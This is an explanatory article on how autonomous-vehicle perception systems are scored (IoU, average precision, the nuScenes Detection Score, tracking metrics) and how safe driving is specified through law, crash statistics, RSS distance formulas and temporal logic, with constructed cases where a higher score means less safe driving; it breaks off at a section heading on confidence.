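# Perception metrics for autonomous vehicles and the specification of safe driving

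## How perception systems work and how they are scored

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors and software in place of a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. One part of the software, the perception system, turns the sensor data into a description of the road and the things on it, such as a car 30 metres ahead moving at 12 metres per second or a pedestrian on the kerb to the right. Another part, the planner, uses that description to choose the vehicle's path and speed. The planner usually has no other information except a map and the vehicle's own position, so if the description omits the pedestrian, it chooses a path and speed as if the pedestrian were not there.

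Developers mostly measure perception on its own. They run the perception system on recorded drives in which people have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, compare its output with those labels, and summarize the comparison as a number such as average precision. This number is a proxy for how safely the vehicle drives, which is what matters but is harder to measure.

### From sensors to steering

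Most test vehicles carry several kinds of sensor because each kind has weaknesses. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded drives in Boston and Singapore with two small electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras give colour and sharp edges, but distance is hard to recover from an image. Lidar places objects very accurately in three dimensions, but its points are sparse and its range typically ends between 50 and 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are sparser than lidar's and less precise in position.

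Perception software usually combines these signals into a list of objects, with one entry for each road user. Each entry holds a class (such as car, pedestrian or cyclist), a speed, and a box with a position, size and heading. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts errors into three kinds: state errors, such as a speed estimate that is too low; existence errors, such as a road user missing from the list; and classification errors, such as a pedestrian listed as a cyclist.

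Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a simple but complete driving system in a simulator. At each time step, a detector took the lidar points and produced a set of boxes, each with a confidence value. The researchers discarded boxes with confidence below 0.3 and removed duplicates that overlapped a more confident box. A tracker then linked each remaining box to the same object's box in the previous frame, and estimated the object's speed as the distance between the two latest box centres divided by the time between them. The planner, a neural network named PlanT, received only objects that had been tracked for four frames in a row. It produced a series of points for the vehicle to drive through, and a controller converted those points into steering and throttle.

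Errors change form as they move down such a chain. At ten frames a second, a box that jumps 10 centimetres too far between two frames adds a metre per second to the estimated speed. A real object that the detector finds with a confidence of 0.25 never reaches the planner, and neither does one that flickers in and out of view every third frame.

Instead of such a chain, some vehicles use an end-to-end system, a learned model that goes from sensor data to a path or driving commands and that developers train as a whole for the driving task. Some of these systems leave out perception as a separate step, and others learn object detection as a side task, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes side tasks that exist only during training from outputs that remain visible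 while the vehicle drives. UniAD, an influential system from 2023, joins detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network, so its detections can still be scored. PARA-Drive, from 2024, learns perception, prediction and planning side by side but keeps only the planning module for driving, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). The vehicle then drives without producing an object list, so a detection score cannot be computed.

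### When a detection counts as correct

A tester scores an object list by comparing it with ground truth, an annotated description of the same scene. Much public research relies on the annotated datasets KITTI (recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012), nuScenes, and the Waymo Open Dataset (introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* by Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019). A reported box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so every benchmark needs a rule for how close the two must be to count as a match.

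The older rule measures overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. KITTI's rules, in cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, require an overlap of 70% for a car and 50% for a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's benchmark uses the same thresholds, and many recent papers, including *WinMamba* (2025), report results on both.

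An overlap rule allows less position error for small objects than for large ones. Sun and colleagues gave their baseline detector a standard vehicle box 4.73 metres long and 2.08 metres wide, and a standard pedestrian box 0.9 metres long. Suppose the detector gets the size and heading exactly right but the position wrong. The vehicle box still passes the 70% test if it is off by up to 83 centimetres forwards or backwards, or 37 centimetres sideways. The pedestrian box fails the easier 50% test once it is more than 30 centimetres off along its length. At 90 centimetres its overlap is zero, the same as if the detector had placed the pedestrian on the wrong side of the street.

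Caesar and colleagues chose a different rule for nuScenes partly for this reason. Their benchmark accepts a match when the centres of the two boxes, seen from above, are within a set distance of each other. It repeats the calculation at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which still follows this protocol, explains that the rule separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which often can't be determined from sparse lidar points. But the rule is loose at the 4-metre setting, where a box can be a whole lane away from the real car and still count as a match.

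The choice between the two rules can decide which detector looks better. When Caesar and colleagues scored several published detectors by overlap, all of them got zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be told apart on those classes. When the same detections were scored by centre distance, with a threshold of 2 metres, the camera-only detector MonoDIS beat both lidar detectors on bicycles.

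After matching, each box and each object falls into one of three groups. A reported box that matches a real object is a true positive. A reported box that matches no real object is a false positive, or phantom. A real object with no matching box is a false negative, or miss. True negatives can't be usefully counted because, as Hoss (2023) points out in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, an object list represents empty road only by leaving it out.

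Hoss describes cases in which these labels conflict with common sense. If a perception system reports one pedestrian twice, and the rules allow only one match per object, the second box counts as a phantom. If it detects only the rear end of a long truck, the centre of the short box may be too far from the centre of the real one for the two to match. The truck then counts as a miss and the short box as a phantom, even though the system detected the part of the truck that a vehicle behind it must avoid hitting.

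Benchmarks also exclude some objects from scoring. Waymo's *3D Detection* rules exclude any annotated box that contains no lidar points. This is fair to developers of detection software, who cannot find what the lidar did not hit, but it also means that a pedestrian the lidar missed completely does not count as a missed detection.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Two ratios summarise the counts:

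- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of reported objects that are real.
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the system reports.

Precision and recall trade off through the confidence threshold, the value below which the developer discards a detection. Raising the threshold removes phantoms but creates misses, and lowering it does the opposite. A single pair of precision and recall figures therefore describes the detector at only one threshold. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds. To draw the curve, the tester ranks the detections from most to least confident, lowers the threshold one detection at a time, and plots precision against recall at each step.

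For example, a detector might make five detections in a scene with four real objects. In order of confidence, they are true, true, false, true and false.

| Detections kept | Latest one | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | true | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | true | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

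Each real object contributes the precision at the moment the detector finds it. The first two contribute 1 each, the third contributes 0.75, and the fourth, which the detector never finds, contributes 0. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.69.

The first phantom in this example ranks above a true detection and lowers that detection's contribution from 1 to 0.75. The second ranks below every true detection and does not change the score of 0.69. A vehicle, though, drives with one threshold, and the average precision is the same whichever threshold its developer chooses. If the developer sets it low enough to keep all five detections, the planner receives both phantoms and may brake for either. If the developer keeps only the top two, the planner receives no phantoms but half of the real objects are missing.

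Benchmarks compute the area in slightly different ways. KITTI originally read the curve at 11 levels of recall, starting from zero, and at each level took the best precision available at that recall or higher. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) showed that a single correct detection in the entire test set was enough for full precision at the zero level, which was worth one eleventh of the maximum score, or about 9 percentage points. KITTI moved to 40 levels, excluding zero, in October 2019, although *WinMamba* still used the 11 levels six years later. nuScenes excludes the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. Two average precision figures are comparable only if they were computed by the same rules.

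Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over object classes, and in nuScenes also over the four matching distances. Every class has equal weight, so among the ten nuScenes classes, traffic cones count as much as pedestrians.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

Average precision treats a match as a match, however wrong the reported speed or heading may be. Caesar and colleagues designed the nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, to bring those qualities in. For every detection within 2 metres of its real object, the benchmark measures five errors:

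- translation, the distance between the centres in metres
- scale, 1 minus the IoU after lining up the two boxes
- orientation, the difference in heading in radians
- velocity, in metres per second
- attribute, the share of wrong labels for things like sitting or standing

It averages each error over the classes and combines the five with mAP:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

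The NDS gives mAP half of the weight and each of the five errors a tenth. For a detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.3, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the mAP term is 5 × 0.60 = 3.00. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 3.35. The NDS is therefore (3.00 + 3.35)/10 = 0.635.

The formula's weights determine how much a gain on one measure counts relative to a gain on another. In this example, cutting the velocity error from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second raises the score by 0.02, and so does raising mAP from 0.60 to 0.64. The designers chose the weights by judgement, and nothing in the formula ties them to how much each error matters on the road. Any average velocity error of 1 metre per second or more earns zero for that item, so an error of 10 metres per second scores the same as an error of 1.

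Two detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested show how NDS differs from mAP. The lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had nearly the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Most of the gap came from errors in estimating speed, which averaged 0.32 metres per second for PointPillars and 1.55 for MonoDIS. That difference would probably affect how well a planner could judge whether there is time to turn across oncoming traffic, and mAP does not measure it.

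### Heading and tracking

Waymo's leaderboard handles heading more simply, using average precision weighted by heading accuracy. A true positive earns full credit if its heading is exactly right, less as the error grows, and none if the box points backwards. This weighting is sensible because the software will predict motion in the wrong direction for a car that appears to face the wrong way. In the baseline results of Sun and colleagues, the weighting lowered the vehicle score only from 63.3 to 62.8, but it lowered the pedestrian score from 62.1 to 50.2, which suggests that the detector often found people but got their heading wrong.

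All of these scores treat each frame separately. Tracking metrics measure how well a system follows objects through time, and the most common is multiple object tracking accuracy, or MOTA. It adds up the misses, phantoms and mismatches (when the tracker confuses one object with another) over all frames, divides by the total number of real objects in those frames, and subtracts the result from 1. The vehicle tracker of Sun and colleagues had 40.0% misses, 17.3% phantoms and 0.14% mismatches, for a MOTA of about 42.5%.

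MOTA still adds up errors across all objects, so twenty missed frames lower the score by the same amount whether they are spread over twenty cars or make up two consecutive seconds of one cyclist's track. Caesar and colleagues added a separate measure, the longest gap in each track, because they considered many short interruptions more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

### Why developers score perception on its own

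Scoring a detector on a recorded drive is an open-loop test because the system's output does not affect what happens next. If the detector misses the car in front, the recorded vehicle still drives as it did before. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the vehicle acts on what it perceives, and its actions change the later scene. A missed car can then lead to a collision, or to a late, hard stop that gives the detector a view not found in the recording. Planners can also be tested either way. Guan and colleagues observe that open-loop tests cannot measure how a system recovers from its own mistakes, while simulated closed-loop tests depend on how well the simulator resembles real traffic.

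The closed-loop test is closer to what people want to know, but open-loop scores are popular because they are much easier to get. Schreier and colleagues computed the detection scores in about four minutes but needed three days to drive a single detector through their simulator routes. Tests on real roads take even longer. Philion, Kar and Fidler note in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) that good systems rarely fail, so measuring their failure rate reliably takes a very large number of miles, and that traffic differs on every drive. With recorded scenes, a developer can change the detector, rerun it on the same data and see within hours whether the score went up, without putting anyone at risk.

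A shared recording also lets different research teams compare their work. KITTI's leaderboard for detecting cars in camera images lists well over a hundred methods on one set of test images, and the top hundred all score between 94.8% and 98.1%. The benchmarks are meant for this kind of ranking. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein stress that the benchmarks' makers did not set out to define a pass mark for safety, so a score of 98% does not show that a vehicle can safely rely on the detector.

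The other attraction is that the scores do not depend on a particular planner. A team can improve its detector before the planner exists, a supplier can sell one perception system to several carmakers, and earlier results remain useful after the planner is rewritten. But the scores also do not reflect how the vehicle would respond to an error. In the worked example, missing the fourth object lowers the maximum score by a quarter whether the object is a parked car far down the street or a car braking hard just ahead. Philion and colleagues warn that a detector can score higher than others on a benchmark without making the vehicle safer, and several researchers have since proposed scores that weight errors by danger.

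Ordinary scores can still be useful even though they do not guarantee safe driving. A detector that misses fewer objects of every kind should, other things being equal, miss fewer of the dangerous ones, and developers who work to raise mAP are assuming roughly this. Whether they are right depends on how often other things are equal and on exactly how safe driving is defined.

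## What safe driving means and how it is specified

A specification defines what a vehicle must and must not do. The intended specification is what passengers, pedestrians and other drivers would want the vehicle to do in every situation, including those no engineer has thought of. It matters most, but nobody has written it down in full. Engineers test against written specifications and regulators enforce them, but these only approximate the intended one, so a vehicle can comply with the text and still drive in a way that almost everyone would call unsafe.

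A better perception score therefore may not help the vehicle meet a written specification, and a vehicle that meets the specification may still not drive safely.

Written specifications take four main forms: legal standards, statistical targets, formulas for safe distances, and rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events.

### The careful and competent driver

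British law defines safe automated driving by comparison with human drivers. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally", meaning to "an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must frame so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads will become safer overall.

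A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The consultation on the draft statement, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), makes this point but does not define "careful and competent". An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition, and members of the public in the department's workshops often found the words ambiguous. But they could describe what such a driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions. The department based most of its ten draft principles on descriptions like these. The third principle, that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", is the closest the draft comes to a requirement on perception. It does not specify which hazards the vehicle must detect, from how far away, or how often it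 may miss one.

The Act is stricter after authorisation than before it. A vehicle needs only a low risk of committing an infraction to gain authorisation, but once it is on the road, a single infraction gives the government grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

No vehicle has had to meet this standard yet. Ministers cannot authorise any until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement, which was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles in late November 2026, according to Salisbury (2026) in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

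In June 2026 a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. They require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor it after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, but in early December 2026 it is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations that draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, a period that runs until the end of January 2027. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, voted to add the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement that does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals, CTV News reported.

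The UN regulation also uses a "competent and careful human driver" as its measure, and is equally vague about who that is. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the driver as a general concept that each manufacturer explains how it applies, with no single approach presumed better than the others. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its perception system is good enough.

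Even the list of things a vehicle must respond to is unsettled. In May 2026 the experts working on the regulation considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

A statistical target defines safe driving by the number of crashes or injuries instead of by what an imagined driver would do. It might require a fleet to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest tenth of them. Such a target measures harm directly, regardless of how the vehicle's software works.

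The Department for Transport considered but rejected a numerical target. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce enough data, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash statistics would also come too late, because they accumulate only after the government has let the vehicles onto the road.

The rarer crashes are, the more driving it takes to show that a vehicle is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety. Over 90 million miles,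 the chance would fall to 5%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises their figure to 30 billion miles. They also argue that the driving must be repeated whenever a developer changes the planning software.

Their argument is strongest for deaths, because injuries are much more common. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once every 50,000 hours, or 1.5 million miles at 30 mph. A large fleet can cover that distance many times over. The Department for Transport cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Statistical targets can therefore work for a fleet that is already large, but they help little in deciding whether to release a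 new vehicle or software version.

A target also needs a number, and Weast shows why choosing one is difficult. A vehicle that causes one injury accident per million hours is 20 times better than a human driver. But a million such vehicles driving at once would cause an injury accident every hour on average, which the public might not accept.

### Formulas for safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed a different approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care. No driver can guarantee never to be in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS asks instead that the vehicle never *cause* a crash, and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It has five rules:

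1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Give way to a driver who ignores your right of way.
4. Take extra care where parked cars, buildings or bends could hide someone.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

RSS turns these rules into mathematics. For the first, it considers the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment, and then it brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap between them is:

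d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a_accel during that time, then brakes by at least a_min,brake. The front car's assumed maximum braking is a_max,brake.

For example, suppose two cars are both travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

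| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | what the rear car covers at its initial speed before it responds | 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.95 m |
| ½ a_accel ρ² | the extra distance from accelerating in that time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min,brake) | what the rear car needs to stop from its new speed, 14.9 m/s | 14.9² / 8 = 27.75 m |
| − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) | minus what the front car covers while it stops | −13.9² / 16 = −12.08 m |

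The safe distance is about 22.9 metres, or 1.6 seconds of driving.

This distance is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula makes it positive at both moments. The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. RSS also requires a "proper response" whenever the gap falls below the safe distance. After its response time, the rear car must brake by at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the same result in KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems, and extended the guarantee to code that runs in simulation.

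The guarantee is only as good as the chosen values. In an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) uses the same accelerations but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which shortens the safe distance in the worked case from 22.9 metres to 18.5. If a cautious engineer instead assumes that the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the safe distance grows to 35 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too defensive for normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Weast adds that the right values vary by place, because people in different countries have different ideas of a safe distance.

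The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. The assumptions concern the road users' motion, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). IEEE followed the standard with a recommended practice in 2024 and an amendment in 2025. The practice describes ways to find suitable values, but complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system, according to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*.

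Other people can also break the assumptions. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, because human drivers will not always follow its rules. Hasuo still considers RSS useful after a crash because it helps establish who was responsible.

### Rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules depend on the order of events as well as on distance. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, so that a computer can check a rule against every moment of a recorded or simulated drive. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, use a version called signal temporal logic, which has these operators:

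- □ A (always): A is true at every moment from now on.
- ◇ A (eventually): A is true at some moment from now on.
- A U B (until): B becomes true at some moment, and A is true until then.
- A R B (release): B stays true until A becomes true, and stays true for good if A never does.
- ○ A (next): A is true at the next time step.

A time interval can limit an operator, so ◇[0,3] A means that A becomes true within three seconds. The remaining symbols come from ordinary logic: ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then".

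Take the rule "stop before the crossing if a pedestrian is there, and do not stop otherwise". Let *near* mean that the vehicle is approaching the crossing and within 40 metres of it, *ped* that a pedestrian is on the crossing or about to step onto it, *stopped* that the vehicle is stationary before the crossing, and *on* that the vehicle is on the crossing. A literal translation has two parts:

Stopping: □((near ∧ ped) → (¬on U stopped))

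Not stopping: □((near ∧ ¬ped) → ¬stopped)

The stopping formula requires the vehicle to stay off the crossing until it has stopped, whenever it is near the crossing and a pedestrian is there. The other formula requires the vehicle to be moving whenever it is near the crossing and no pedestrian is there.

This translation does not work. If the pedestrian leaves the crossing while the vehicle is still braking, the stopping formula still requires a stop, because the pedestrian was there a moment ago, but the other formula forbids it, because nobody is there now. Unless another pedestrian arrives, no way of driving satisfies both. The stopping formula also allows the vehicle to halt for an instant at the edge of the crossing and then drive at the pedestrian. The other formula forbids the vehicle from waiting at a red light or in a queue.

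A better version is:

Stopping: □((near ∧ ped) → (¬ped R ¬on))

Not stopping: □((near ∧ ¬ped) → ◇[0,3](¬stopped ∨ ped ∨ other))

Now the vehicle must stay off the crossing until the pedestrian has gone, however long that takes. If nobody is there, it must be moving within three seconds unless a new pedestrian arrives or there is some *other* reason to stop. The stopping formula no longer requires the vehicle to stop, so a vehicle that slows down early and lets the pedestrian finish crossing complies with it, which is probably what the person who wrote the rule wanted. But somebody still has to list every *other* good reason to stop. And a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour breaks the stopping formula if a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead, because it needs 12 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s².

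Specialists can make such mistakes too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a formula for avoiding collisions with two other cars, but it joins the conditions for each car with "and", so the vehicle breaks the rule as printed only if it hits both at the same moment. They presumably meant that it must not hit either.

Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a vehicle met or broke a rule. If the safe distance is 22.9 metres throughout a drive and the smallest gap is 25 metres, the margin is 2.1 metres. If the smallest gap is 20 metres, the margin is −2.9 metres, and the vehicle broke the rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated the RSS rules for motorways into temporal logic and used a program to search for simulated drives with negative margins. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, because the original gives equations of motion but no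 logical form from which to derive the rules' consequences.

### When the forms disagree

A vehicle can comply with one kind of specification and violate another. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has halted with its red lights flashing, and some driverless taxis have failed to do so. A vehicle that passes such a bus in the next lane can keep every safe distance in RSS, to the front and to the side. The fourth RSS rule might make it slow down in case a child is hidden behind the bus, but the distance formulas don't require it to stop.

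Obeying traffic law is not enough either. Weast describes a vehicle that has a green light while another driver runs the red. The vehicle has the right of way, but a careful driver would brake. RSS covers this case with its third rule.

RSS can also conflict with a statistical target. If a vehicle often brakes sharply and drivers following too closely often run into it, those drivers are responsible under RSS, but the vehicle's fleet still has a high collision rate.

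A fleet can meet a statistical target while putting some people in more danger. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people over a certain distance, including 50 wheelchair users, and an automated fleet injures 500 people over the same distance, including 100 wheelchair users. The fleet has halved total injuries but doubled injuries to wheelchair users. A perception system trained on few examples of wheelchairs could produce this result. Under the British draft principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the principles don't define which groups count or how large an increase is disproportionate.

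### Why RSS depends on correct perception

Engineers or regulators choose the response time and the accelerations in the RSS formula in advance. Perception estimates the gap and the speed of the car in front. In the worked example, if perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the calculated safe distance falls from 22.9 metres to 19.2. The planner then treats a gap of 20 metres as safe when it is almost three metres too short. If perception misses the front car altogether, the planner cannot apply the formula to it.

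The crossing rule has the same weakness. It depends on whether a pedestrian is actually there, but the planner uses only its object list. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner can follow the rule according to the list while the vehicle drives at a real person. The vehicle also stops unnecessarily when the list includes a pedestrian who isn't there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave such errors out. Their guarantee covers what they call nominal safety, which is whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. Weast writes that if nothing else on the vehicle fails and other road users stay within the assumptions, "only sensing failures could possibly lead to a safety incident". The proof thus makes the planner's part of the problem much smaller, and safety then depends mainly on perception.

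Mobileye defends this division by arguing that perception is easier to check. Sensor data depends only a little on how the vehicle drives, so developers can test perception on recorded data with ground truth. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that with redundant sensing systems, about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, instead of a billion hours of driving. But these tests still need a definition of a perception failure, and average precision counts a missed object the same whether or not the miss endangers anyone.

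Weast proposes counting only the failures that could stop the vehicle from complying with the safety model. A missed object 50 metres off the side of the road does not count, because RSS would not have required a response to it. Weast is also not very concerned about phantom objects, arguing that unnecessary braking is uncomfortable but will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. However, Weast also observes that human drivers often follow too closely, so that condition will often not be met.

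Defining failures through the safety model is a sensible way to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, but the definition has the same gaps as the model. If a perception system misses the flashing lights on a stopped school bus, the vehicle can still keep every RSS distance, so the error does not count as a failure.

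## Constructed cases in which a better score means less safe driving

A benchmark score can rise while the vehicle becomes more dangerous, because every score depends on simplifying assumptions that do not hold in all traffic. Small constructed cases, each with imaginary detectors A and B, show that this can happen and where the assumptions fail. They do not show how often it happens.

### Location

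Detectors A and B are tested on the same twenty cars and each misses one, so both have a recall of 95%. A misses a parked car 50 metres away, while B misses the car directly in front, 10 metres away in slow traffic. A's vehicle drives on as it should, but B's may accelerate into the car ahead. If A misses a second parked car, its recall falls to 90% and B has the better score.

Recall counts a missed car the same wherever it is, and mAP does likewise for false detections. Philion and colleagues point out that a detector that always reports a non-existent object right in front of the vehicle gets roughly the same mAP as one that always puts it 30 metres behind. They also deleted five vehicles at a time from otherwise perfect object lists and found that the NDS hardly changed with the distance or speed of the missing vehicles.

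### Persistence

Suppose that A and B both miss 5% of cars in an average frame. A's misses are independent from frame to frame, so its chance of missing a particular car in ten consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. B misses the same 5% of cars in every frame, so its chance of missing a particular car in all ten is 5%. At ten frames a second, ten frames last one second. If A missed 6% of cars, it would have lower recall than B, but its chance of missing a particular car ten times in a row would still be below one in a trillion.

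A score that treats frames separately can't distinguish these patterns. Real detectors are somewhere between A and B. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how many frames a detector needed to find each new object in 120 video clips of vehicles and animals. Most delays were roughly what they would be if detections in different frames were independent, but far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. Some objects are hard to see, and a detector that misses one of them in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

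When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay grew from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. They also found a real case in which the detector with the higher mAP responded slightly more slowly. This detector, which saved computing time by fully analysing only every tenth frame, had an mAP of 0.613 and an average delay of 11.6 frames. A half-trained detector that analysed every frame had an mAP of 0.567 and an average delay of 11.2 frames.

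How much a gap in detection matters depends on the rest of the software. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker keeps tracking a stopped car through short gaps but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. Scattered misses do no harm in this example. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator and fed object lists with artificial errors to its planner. When the vehicle followed another car, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did.

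### Position

In the example of two cars travelling at 50 km/h, the RSS safe distance is 22.9 metres. If the real gap is 21 metres, the rear car should brake. Detector A reports the front car 5 metres too close, at 16 metres, and detector B reports it 3 metres too far away, at 24 metres. B's box counts as a match under the loosest nuScenes threshold, which allows an error of up to 4 metres. A's box fails at every threshold, so it counts as both a missed car and a false positive. B therefore scores better, even though the rear car would brake with A and would treat the unsafe gap as safe with B.

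The matching rule depends only on the size of an error, but the planner is also affected by the error's direction and by whether it crosses the threshold at which the right decision changes. The NDS does not capture B's mistake either, because its position-error term excludes boxes more than 2 metres from the true position.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such an error a safety-critical miss. They argue that ordinary measurement errors will rarely cause one if the vehicle keeps some margin beyond the minimum distance. This is reasonable when following a car, where a margin is easy to keep, but there is less room to the side. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), an error of about 1 metre can place a car in the wrong lane, yet a box 1.5 metres off still counts as a match at two of the four nuScenes matching thresholds.

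Some metrics deliberately allow more error in distance. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) introduced one for camera detectors on Waymo's dataset. The metric ignores distance errors up to a set percentage of the object's real distance, such as 10%. At 10%, a detector could place a car 23 metres away, beyond the RSS line, when it is really at 21, and the detection would still count as fully correct.

This tolerance changes the ranking. On vehicles, the lidar detector PointPillars led the camera detector BEVFormer by 78.6% to 50.7% under the ordinary rule. With the 10% tolerance, BEVFormer led by 82.9% to 80.7%. A variant that deducts points for the distance error put PointPillars ahead again, 76.7% to 68.8%. *LET-3D-AP* argues that detecting a car in roughly the right place is still useful to the planner, which is surely true compared with missing the car entirely. But the paper did not test any of the rankings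 by driving.

### Confidence

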